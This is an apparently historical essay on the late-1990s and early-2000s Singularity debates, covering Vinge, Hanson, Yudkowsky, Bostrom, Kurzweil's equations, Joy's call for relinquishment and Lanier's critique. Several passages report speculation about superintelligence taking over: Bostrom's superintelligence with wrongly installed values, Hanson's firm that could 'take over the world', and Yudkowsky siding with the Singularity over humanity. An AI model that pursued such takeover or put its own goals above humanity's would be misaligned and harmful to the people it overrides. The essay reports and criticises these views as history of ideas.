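Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He granted that people would build human-level machines but doubted that the machines would change everything within weeks. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists had not managed to use theirs to make themselves smarter. A superfast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To alter the world, it would need money and the cooperation of companies, workers and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. More's best evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but their productivity had begun to improve visibly only in the previous few years, once they reorganised their work around the computers.

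Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made the same point mathematically. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Under the equation dW/dt = kW², for instance, W reaches infinity at a finite date, but subtracting even a tiny term cW³ makes W level off at k/c. The resistance Benford had in mind included power failures, glitches and the anger of everybody left behind. Sandberg added that knowledge had become so specialised that a small group could hardly get far ahead in every field at once. He guessed that the minimum number of people needed to keep technology developing lay between a small nation and the whole world economy.

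Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the leap to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. In *Singularity Analysis* he described a self-improving program by its intelligence, its computing power and how efficiently it used that power. Greater intelligence lets the program improve its code, better code makes it more intelligent, and the process either sustains itself or stalls. He conceded that it might stall at exactly the human level, because all humans seem to have ended up at about the same level. He argued against this for several pages, repeatedly acknowledging that More could be right, and guessed that the program would break through within ten years.

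Yudkowsky had less to say about factories and institutions. He assumed that a superintelligence could use nanotechnology to build whatever it needed without them, and he cited Drexler to the list as his authority. If Drexler worried about whether anyone could program such machines, Yudkowsky would assure him that this part was more probable. Each man might have been right about his own field, but the rapid Singularity depended on both being right.

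### Whether anyone can know what comes afterwards

Bostrom complained that "the singularity" could mean at least three things, which he called verticality (progress so fast that its graph is nearly vertical), superintelligence (minds greater than human) and unpredictability (the same idea as the prediction horizon). Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether there would have been a singularity if verticality and superintelligence came true but unpredictability did not.

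Bostrom thought unpredictability was the weakest claim and also did the most harm. The claim is that knowledge of the period after the Singularity is unobtainable, which is much stronger than saying that people lack it now. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help. Bostrom himself predicted that superintelligences would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that the world would come to reflect whatever values their creators had given them. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He allowed that the creators might install the wrong values by accident, but treated that as a serious mistake rather than the likely result.

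Several others argued that Vinge's comparison with goldfish was misleading. Hanson wrote that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans can and also have sciences of mind to help them. Sullivan compared the gap between humans and Powers to the gap between an old computer and a new one with more memory. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, pointed out that a prediction only has to identify some futures as more probable than others. Physics and computer science already rule out some things for any mind, such as signalling faster than light. Finney noted that even insects predict people reasonably well. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it treats people as large animals to avoid, which is a successful prediction because some people carry nets.

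Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still intuitively favoured the stronger version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's level-headed view more plausible. He suggested, for example, that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, while everything beneath it supplied extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson wrote on the list that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point, and that they still disagreed about timing.

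Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded anyone for speculating about the world after the Singularity. Vinge did not quite do that, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation himself and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

### The Singularity as destiny

Sandberg had thought about this problem before the debate, and Broderick quoted him in his comment. Sandberg distinguished three versions of the Singularity: the Transcension, in which people turn into something unknowable; the Inflexion Point, when the curve of progress begins to slow down; and the Wall, which is the prediction horizon. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous because it was the most overwhelming. People could easily see it as destiny, it ended discussion much as "It is the Will of God" does, and many people felt helpless because they saw it as all-powerful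 and inevitable.

In the same debate, Yudkowsky, who had called himself an advocate of the Transcension, stated as fact that the Singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us", unless a species destroys itself first. He warned that if he had to choose between humanity and the Singularity, he would side with the Singularity. In another post, he told Hanson that Vinge was "the person who noticed" the Singularity, not its inventor.

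Still, he believed that people could influence when the Singularity happened. In the same comment, he wrote, "The Singularity is when we make it." He had T-shirts printed with "Singularity 2005" and explained that this was a target date, not a prediction. His claim that the Singularity was inevitable, the strongest in the debate, rested partly on his own career plans. On the list, he was more direct about why he believed it would happen: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he would need about five years, given computing power equal to a brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

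Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly certain. Vinge admitted that he felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and distrusted his own reaction for that reason. He observed that this pairing of claims had driven many of history's most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. He called it a "meme-template", a meme being an idea regarded as copying itself from mind to mind. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and that people should compare events with their scenarios and take part as constructively as they could.

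The novelist David Brin placed the Singularity in a long line of technological dreams of transcendence, alongside eugenics, free nuclear energy and space colonies. He said he believed in it anyway because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to hope for the Singularity but not evidence that it will happen. In reply, Vinge worried that his own thinking was wishful too. He suspected he had entered the field hoping that logic would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs".

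Chislenko came closest to a plan for steering the future. He thought the tools of his day would shape the world beyond the horizon, so people had a "historical duty" to build tools for the future they wanted. He contributed a design for an economy of cooperating software agents and hoped more people would work on such projects.

### Vinge's ranking

On 15 September Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he said it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small connected computers. He ranked "no Singularity" second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification, the route he had recommended to NASA five years earlier, tied for third with Metaman, an idea from a book by Gregory Stock in which people and machines gradually merge into one global organism.

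He explained the possible failure with what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-serious rule that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, which he repeated in 2003. If the rule held, every attempt at a very large system would collapse under its own bugs, and analysts in 2050 would say this had been obvious all along.

Vinge also suggested a way to tell which outcome was more likely. If programmers kept designing large systems step by step, knowing what each part would do, he would bet on Murphy. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. This was a better test than most forecasters of the period offered, and later developments supported him fairly well. By about 2012 researchers were getting their best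 results in image recognition from neural networks, which they train on examples instead of programming step by step.

The ranking exasperated Hanson. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote, conceding that he had been wrong to expect a focused discussion. He now thought Vinge used "singularity" to mean just that big changes would come when superhumans arrived, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. This was a little unfair, since Vinge had given reasons for both, but Vinge had moved the boldest claims out of the definition, so critics could no longer use them against the idea itself.

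Yudkowsky summed up the two weeks of discussion in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Hanson, an economist, sees a rapid but knowable revolution, while Yudkowsky sees intelligence tearing down "the foundations of the world". Another member, Mitchell Porter, said he had settled all the open questions by flipping a coin.

The comments stayed online, and in 2013 the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted those of eight contributors as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Yudkowsky was not among the eight. He and Hanson had resumed their argument in 2008, in blog posts that later became a book by the two of them. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company with tools so good that it could suddenly "take over the world", and asked what would convince them that it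 had even a tiny chance of doing so.

### A letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal

In December 1999 the columnist Michael Swaine told readers of Dr. Dobb's Journal, a magazine for programmers, that the Singularity meant rapid change and the failure of prediction that results from it. Yudkowsky wrote a letter correcting him, which the magazine published in March 2000. The following year he posted the full letter to the list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

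By Yudkowsky's account, the word "singularity" first meant a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future, and finally infinities again. Once Vinge had named the Singularity, others tried to calculate its date. Some matched Moore's law to an estimate of the brain's power and got 2035, which Yudkowsky already considered obsolete. Others used the year when engineers would work with single atoms, or when life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. Some people, including Yudkowsky, had also speculated half-seriously about machines that doubled their own speed at ever shorter intervals. Readers combined the two ideas and began to call any graph that shot up to infinity a singularity. Yudkowsky's example was world population, which fitted a curve that reached infinity in 2029 and had nothing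 to do with intelligence. Sandberg and Chislenko had both noted in 1998 that population growth had already slowed.

The letter is a good account of the confusion, although Yudkowsky credited Vinge with first using the word about the future and left out Ulam's 1958 sentence. He also understated his own part, since "Staring into the Singularity" had spread the idea of a countdown to infinity more effectively than most. He concluded that the word really meant the arrival of minds greater than human and the resulting failure of prediction. That definition again combined the two claims that Bostrom had asked everyone to keep separate, and it restored the claim of unpredictability that Vinge had softened eighteen months earlier.

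## Kurzweil, Joy and Lanier at the height of the dot-com boom, 1999 to 2001

By the time Dr. Dobb's Journal printed Yudkowsky's letter, general readers could find the idea in bookshops. Two computer scientists had published books in 1999 arguing that machines would overtake human minds in the coming century. Hans Moravec, whose forecasts Vinge and McKenna had both used, wrote *Robot*. Ray Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which became a bestseller and, according to the press profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001), revived a long-neglected debate about machine intelligence.

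Kurzweil had invented a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people and had founded companies that sold speech recognition, so journalists could introduce him as an inventor rather than an enthusiast from a mailing list. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing, not because engineers can't make them work. He began to track how quickly processors, memory and communications improved, so that he could design products for the components that would exist when he finished. These forecasts covered the next few years in an industry he knew. With the law of accelerating returns, he applied the same method to the history of life and to the next hundred years.

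### Five kinds of computer

Kurzweil first stated the law in terms of "order". In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, his short version for Scientific American, he wrote that as order increases exponentially, the time between important events gets shorter. By order he meant how well information fits a purpose, which in biology is survival. Like the Extropians' extropy, order in this sense has no unit of measurement. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein found this part of the book more startling than the intelligent machines, because it made the speed of change independent of any particular technology.

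Kurzweil (2001) set out the full argument in a long web essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that evolution uses the products of each stage to make the next, so each stage goes faster. DNA allowed quicker biological experiments than anything before it, and engineers now use computers to design computers. A successful process also attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he expected a single accelerating curve to run through both.

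Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Like Broderick, he pictured a chain of S-curves, with a new method taking over as engineers exhaust the old one, and he claimed that together these curves produce continuing exponential growth.

Computing was Kurzweil's best example. Moore's law describes only the shrinking of transistors on a chip, and he expected that to end by 2019. He therefore plotted a broader measure, the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, for 49 well-known machines, starting with the tabulators that the US Census used in 1890. The machines belonged to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Progress continued through all four changes of technology and sped up. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and about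 one year by 2000. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

This extension of Moore's law backwards is the strongest part of his case. It shows that cheaper computing didn't depend on silicon, so the end of one technology is a poor reason to expect the end of progress. But four such changes in one industry don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil considered the usual objection that growth stops when resources run out, as with rabbits in Australia. He replied that technology builds on its own earlier results and on human ingenuity, and that the physical limits of matter and energy were more than a century away. His reply addresses the limits of physics, but not whether engineers will find each new method in time, or at a price anyone will pay.

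### The equations

An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives the growth from a few assumptions. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. To make the growth rate itself rise, he added spending on computers, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on how many machines there are as well as on how fast they run:

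dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

where W₀ is a constant. Mathematicians call this a double exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. (The 2001 essay has a faulty version. The formula printed there works out as a constant raised to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential.)

So the acceleration comes from an assumption about spending. If spending levelled off, the same equations would give ordinary exponential growth. The equations also assume that new knowledge never gets harder to find. In 1998 Hanson had used the example of an engineer that improves itself by 1% at a time to show how much depends on this second assumption.

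Kurzweil also fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The doubling times below follow from this formula, and the comparisons with brains use his estimate that one human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
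| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶, one human brain | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10²⁶, all human brains | 8 months |

Kurzweil's curve is so steep that errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on his dates. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that structures inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain much more powerful than people thought. Kurzweil answered that if this multiplied the brain's power by a thousand, it would delay his forecast by about nine years, and that a factor of a billion would delay it by about 24. With doublings every eighteen months, the usual reading of Moore's law, a factor of a billion would take about 45 years to close, so his dates are very sensitive to errors about the growth rate.

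Neither kind of exponential ever reaches infinity. The appendix mentions equations that do so at a finite date, but Kurzweil rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He used "the Singularity" to mean the stretch of the curve where growth is so fast that it would look vertical to an unenhanced person. He also rejected the prediction horizon and thought people could already say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. He expected people to keep up by merging with their machines.

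### Twenty thousand years and the year 2045

The number that people most often repeated from the essay was that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress. Kurzweil thought the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. Take the rate in 2000 as one year of progress per year. If the first decade runs at twice that rate, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the century contains

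10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same method explains Kurzweil's remark that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. The first two decades bring 20 and 40 years of progress, and half of the third brings another 40. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total for the century is about 14,800 years, almost all of it near the end. In a talk summarised in the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, he estimated 10,000 years of change in the first 90 years and 20,000 in the full hundred.

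A Princeton blogger pointed out in CITP Blog's *How Much Progress?* that if progress doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 contained as much of it as the whole period from a million years BC to 1992. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time used to be longer, which makes the past total larger. But he still valued the twentieth century at only 20 to 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and in the 2005 book he expected the world to make that much progress again by 2014. The twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and it is hard to think of a definition of progress by which the next fourteen years brought as much.

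The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objected that Kurzweil's reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd" when taken literally. Kurzweil had written that after 2000 the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles steadily, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years and then shrink more and more slowly. Kurzweil's figures therefore don't imply infinite progress, but they still rely on a "year of progress", which nobody can define.

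Kurzweil's curve has no natural breaking point, so he had to choose a date for the Singularity, and he chose 2045. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's machines would have a billion times that capacity. His fitted curve reaches that level in 2049, but four years is a small discrepancy for such a forecast. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, asked why a factor of a billion should mark the event. By Kurzweil's reckoning, a single year's production would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not be disruptive enough.

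### How a trend became a law

Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web to show that acceleration had occurred throughout history, not just in computing. He plotted the time since each event against the wait until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell near a straight line. The waits shrank from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the web.

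The obvious objection is that Kurzweil picked the events himself. He replied by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events from such lists into 28 clusters. The points still followed a line, though with more scatter.

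Using fifteen lists is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose events to suit himself, but the lists may all share the same bias. Modern people compiled all of them, and they know the recent past in detail and the distant past in large blocks. The straight line is itself a reason for caution. It means that each wait between events is a roughly constant fraction of the time between the event and the present, so events crowd together without limit just before today, whenever today is. A medieval chronicler could probably have drawn a similar line that ended in the Middle Ages. Exponential growth would not produce a straight line on such a chart, so the line doesn't support a doubling every decade.

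Kurzweil nevertheless called the pattern a law, and when the website Edge asked its contributors for laws in their own names, he offered this one as "Kurzweil's Law" in *What's Your Law?* (2004). The word "law" suggests that people will go on doing what they have done so far, whatever they decide. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the claim of inevitability to this step, since Kurzweil offers the law as proof that the Singularity is certain and not merely likely. In his essay he described nanotechnology as "simply the inevitable end result" of a trend towards smaller things. He also mentioned a more modest explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, who thought it was a set of expectations and goals that the industry had adopted. Kurzweil thought there was "something more profound going on", but if Isaac was right, the curve is smooth partly because companies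 plan to stay on it, and they could plan something else.

Kurzweil also had an argument that did not depend on curves. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly cleverer version sold better than the one before. The previous version was worth perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the one before that was impossible to give away. Three surviving competitors stayed close together in quality, and companies that fell behind went out of business. He argued that millions of small, profitable steps like these would lead to human-level machines, and that to stop them "we would have to repeal capitalism". This is Vinge's argument from competition, supported by evidence from Kurzweil's own business. It explains convincingly why no single company could stop, but it applies much less well to governments, which have often restricted profitable products without abolishing capitalism.

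Kurzweil treated the outcome as open. He wrote that the story of the century "has not yet been written" and that people would have to work hard to make the technology serve human values. But most readers were not engineers, and he gave them little to do. Under the essay's last heading, "Plan to Stick Around", he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. He therefore advised readers to look after their health "for just a little while longer", which is about as close as any major text of the period comes to telling people to wait. The predicted rise in life expectancy did not happen.

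### Bill Joy asks people to stop

Bill Joy, Kurzweil's most influential early reader, was alarmed. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, whose computers ran much of the commercial internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, after both had spoken at a technology conference. He tried out his argument in October 1999, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. He told his audience that by 2029 engineers should be able to mass-produce computers a million times more powerful than existing ones. *Wired* published the expanded version as its cover story in April 2000.

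Joy therefore accepted the trend. He wrote about what people might do with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which he feared would make human beings an endangered species. The weapons of the twentieth century had required large teams, a lot of money and rare materials. The new dangers would depend mainly on knowledge, so small groups could create them. Engineered germs or tiny machines that copy themselves could also spread without further help. Joy concluded that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment. He had a precedent in biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and most countries banned by treaty a few years later.

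Joy's article reached well beyond *Wired*'s readers. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, was still explaining it to readers of a New Jersey business weekly in October. In May, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropians' website, called relinquishment unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring the people who had already studied these questions.

Kurzweil gave the fullest reply. He agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and usually defended him against people who thought self-copying machines were a century away. But he argued that giving up a whole field would only push it underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. It would also mean telling cancer patients that research on their treatments had stopped. He supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers could, for example, agree not to build machines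 that could copy themselves in the natural environment, or make self-copying machines depend on instructions from a secure central computer. He did not seem to notice how much this conceded. If engineers can agree not to build one kind of machine, the trend does not dictate everything, and the argument is about how much people can refuse to build.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a reason for reassurance. People had worried that they would destroy the networks, but defences had developed alongside them and the damage had stayed small. When critics answered that computer viruses don't kill anyone, he said this strengthened his case, because people would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. This may be true of threats that leave time for a response. Users can restore a computer from a backup after the first attack, but Joy was worried about cases where the first attack might leave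 no chance of recovery.

### A Saturday at Stanford

The opponents met on 1 April 2000 in a crowded Stanford auditorium, at a public symposium on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised it. The Doug Engelbart Institute preserves the announcement. A notice on the technology site Slashdot, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, drew 326 comments, and Dr. Dobb's later put a recording online.

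Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report written by an audience member four days after the event, estimates an overflow crowd of 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel with people who took it for granted that machines might have something like minds, because he did not want to spend the afternoon debating whether they could. Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec were on the panel, along with Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, and the astronomer Frank Drake. This selection made Joy look like an opponent of technology, although he differed from the others mainly in being frightened.

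Several people answered Joy that these technologies could not be stopped. In a talk transcribed on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec put the possibility of stopping them at "essentially zero". He started from Joy's own premise that the work needs no special materials and can go on at a small scale. He concluded that nobody can prevent it, and said companies gain from every small improvement. He recalled a 1980s slogan from American industry, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". If someone did create a disease, he expected a thousand times as many people to work on the cure. Merkle added that bad people would get the technology anyway, as the psychologist Craig Kaplan noted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000).

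Moravec had found a real difficulty in Joy's argument. A technology that is cheap and easy to hide is both more dangerous and harder to ban. Most countries gave up biological weapons, for example, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and secretly built an enormous programme. The difficulty is greater for germs than for robots. A germ might need only a small laboratory, whereas Moravec expected a large commercial industry to develop intelligent robots over thirty or forty years, beginning with a vacuum cleaner about as clever as a guppy. A government can find and regulate an industry of that size.

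Holland took a position between the two. He compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, after which people set up bodies to discuss and regulate the dangers, and said that the main thing was to avoid mistakes nobody could recover from. He also doubted the forecasts, because software was improving much more slowly than hardware. Koza offered some evidence on the other side. His programs evolved solutions to design problems, and they began to match human results after one to three "brain-seconds" of computing, a unit he put at about 10¹⁵ operations. Kelly thought people should bring up robots like children, train them to be good citizens and eventually let them go.

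Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on software and hardware. Everyone laughed, including the Ceptual Institute's reporter, while Joy looked hurt. Within half an hour Kurzweil conceded that developing absolutely everything at full speed was probably, in the reporter's paraphrase, "a naive and sophomoric tack". The reporter plainly sympathised with Joy, so the account may make the scene sound more dramatic than it was. When the session ended, people crowded round Joy in the hallway for most of an hour.

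### Lanier on responsibility

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work in virtual reality, attacked a set of beliefs that Kurzweil and Joy had in common. He called these beliefs "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto*, which Edge published in September 2000. Its adherents held that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that ever faster computers would soon transform life and matter. The American Prospect observed that most manifestos proclaim a new theory, whereas Lanier's tried to deflate one that was already complete.

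Lanier argued that hardware was improving much as Kurzweil described but that software was not. Large programs remained fragile and full of errors, and faster machines had mostly let people write bigger bad programs. A superhuman mind would need software far beyond what programmers knew how to write. Vinge had made the same point half-jokingly in his counterpoint to Moore's law. Kurzweil replied that speech-recognition programs had fallen in price from $5,000 to $50 between 1985 and 2000 while their vocabulary grew a hundredfold, and that engineers could copy the brain's design instead of inventing one. Later events favoured Kurzweil on this question, though not his preferred method. Neural networks avoided much of the difficulty, and they improve as hardware gets cheaper.

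Lanier's complaint about responsibility applied however well software turned out. He thought that treating machines as autonomous let people give up responsibility for them, and that believing in this autonomy would help bring it about. Suppose a bank lets a program refuse loans. Somebody wrote the program and somebody at the bank decided to obey it, but if everyone regards the refusal as the computer's decision, the applicant has nobody to complain to. The belief that machine minds are inevitable has the same effect on a larger scale, because an engineer who holds it has little reason to ask whether to work on superhuman machines. Joy, too, wrote as though the technology would do terrible things by itself unless people stopped it.

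The criticism applies well to Kurzweil's law, which describes progress as a curve and leaves out individual choices. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who thought the Singularity would happen because he would build it himself and who, if anything, had too strong a sense of responsibility.

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier also predicted that bad software would keep medical treatments for extreme long life expensive even if everything else became cheap. He thought the world could absorb near-immortality for a few rich people, but not for everyone. This was a more practical worry than extinction, and close to the question of ownership that Dery had raised about the Californian magazines.

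Kurzweil's reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, agreed with one of Lanier's six objections, that subjective experience is real and important. The Extropians' list received Lanier's essay more warmly than one might expect. Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". Anders Sandberg, who had warned in 1998 against treating the Singularity as destiny, was less impressed by the essay as a whole but agreed that much writing about technology and the end of history, including some of his own, was badly thought out.

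### The boom, the crash and a rock album

*Excerpts from “One Half of a Manifesto”* reprints Lanier's opening remark that the computer revolution had overwhelmed the mainstream "by taking over the economy". The boom had made Kurzweil's claims easier to believe, because people seemed to be living through them. Businesses talked about "internet time", in which a company was supposed to go through several ordinary years in one. The Nasdaq index rose by 86 per cent in 1999, and its chart bent upwards like the ones in Kurzweil's book. Young programmers became millionaires when their employers went public. Kurzweil used the internet to illustrate exponential growth. Hardly anyone noticed when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years during the 1980s, but everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time.

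He also counted the boom as evidence, and titled one section of the 2001 essay "The Double Exponential Growth of the Economy During the 1990s Was Not a Bubble". He wrote that economists, the Federal Reserve and investors all underestimated growth because they assumed it was linear. The essay opens with a joking promise that "you", meaning its readers collectively, will get $40 trillion by reading and understanding it. Kurzweil calculated that if everybody accepted the exponential view, share prices should triple, adding $40 trillion to the roughly $20 trillion that the world's shares were worth.

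By then the Nasdaq had lost about half its value since peaking three weeks before the Stanford symposium, as Joy's article was reaching readers. Kurzweil blamed high interest rates for the losses and expected the shares of internet trading companies to "come back strongly". He correctly predicted that the 2001 recession would be short and shallow, but the Nasdaq kept falling and many of the companies never recovered.

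Popular interest continued for a while after share prices fell. In December 2000 the Toronto rock band Our Lady Peace released an album called *Spiritual Machines*. The guitarist, Mike Turner, had been reading Kurzweil's book on the tour bus and lent it to the singer, Raine Maida, according to Houston Press' *Our Lady Peace*. Kurzweil recorded passages from the book, which appear between the songs as six spoken tracks, according to PopMatters' *Our Lady Peace Look Back at ‘Spiritual Machines’ a Decade Later*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Our Lady Peace* reports sales of more than 200,000 copies in Canada, about twice what Mondo 2000 sold at its peak. Two radio hits helped, however, and the Houston Press reviewer thought the record didn't really come across as a concept album. The album is good evidence that Kurzweil's ideas had become familiar enough for a rock band to use as decoration,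 though only weak evidence that anyone believed them.

The crash hurt the idea of the Singularity less than one might have expected. Processors and networks kept improving while share prices collapsed, and enthusiasts had always cared more about hardware than about shares. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the share prices of 1997 to 2000 had been far above anything that even exponential growth could justify, and that use of the internet had grown smoothly through both boom and bust. He compared the episode to the railway mania of the 1830s. He was right to distinguish a technology from the price of its shares, but in 2001 he had presented the boom as a product of his law of accelerating returns, and in 2005 he did not treat the bust as evidence against it. The book also repeated his joke about the reader's fortune, with the sum raised to eighty trillion dollars.

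## The Singularitarians and the plan to build the Singularity, 1999 to 2005

Yudkowsky wanted people to build the Singularity, while Kurzweil advised his readers to look after their health and live long enough to see it. On 1 January 2000, more than a year before Kurzweil's essay came out, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list in *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he had finished a 403-kilobyte plan for reaching the Singularity, with a target date of 2010. He put the same date on a set of principles for a movement. He was twenty, and he warned in the plan that he would soon have to work on it part-time unless somebody paid him.

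The movement took its name from a word Mark Plus coined in 1991 for a believer in the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The word now referred to the event itself instead of the idea, and to working for it instead of believing in it. This definition excluded people who merely thought a Singularity probable, as most of Kurzweil's readers did.

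### "Absolutely contingent"

The new definition makes sense only if people can change the chance of a Singularity. On 8 April 1999 Lyle Burkhead had asked on the list whether the Singularity would happen regardless of what any particular person did, or was contingent. "Absolutely contingent," Yudkowsky replied. He said there would be no Singularity if self-copying machines, the "grey goo" of nanotechnology, ate the planet. But he thought that it would occur eventually if anyone survived, and that without it someone would eventually blow up the planet. He saw "no realistic stable states except those two".

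A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that in any year there is a chance s of a Singularity and a chance d of total destruction. If neither chance ever changes, one of the two events is bound to happen sooner or later, and the probability that the Singularity comes first is

P = s/(s + d).

If both chances are 1% a year, P is 50%. Doubling s to 2% raises P to 67%, and so does halving d to 0.5%.

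So Yudkowsky did give up the usual claim that the Singularity was inevitable, since people's actions would determine which ending they got. But he still held that history must end in either the Singularity or destruction. That belief gives people a reason to act, but not a reason to hurry. Making destruction less likely improves the odds just as much as making the Singularity more likely, so he needed a further argument for speed.

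Yudkowsky also needed to rule out a third outcome, in which people carry on as they are. He argued in the *Principles* that if humanity lasts another thousand years, somebody will alter a brain or write an AI whatever safeguards exist, and that in a million years even evolution would produce a superintelligence. He also argued that if a species could stay at the human level forever, some older one would have filled the universe by now, including the Earth. This argument draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations. But he admitted that he could not think of any future for an intelligent species, with or without a Singularity, that fitted this absence. If the evidence counts against every outcome, he can't use it to rule out just one. His other two arguments are about what will happen within a thousand or a million years, so they are weak reasons for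 trying to reach the Singularity in ten.

In June 1999, while list members were discussing a project to draw up a timeline to 2020, Yudkowsky suggested that the whole difference was that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals." He mentioned that he had just started writing "The Path to Singularity".

### The rules of the movement

Four of the nine principles defined a Singularitarian, and the other five described traits that most Singularitarians shared. The principle on activism included a scale, on which helping when a chance turned up counted as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and making plans and creating opportunities as 80%. The movement had very few tasks to give out, and Yudkowsky conceded that for many members activism might for now consist "simply of waiting for something to do".

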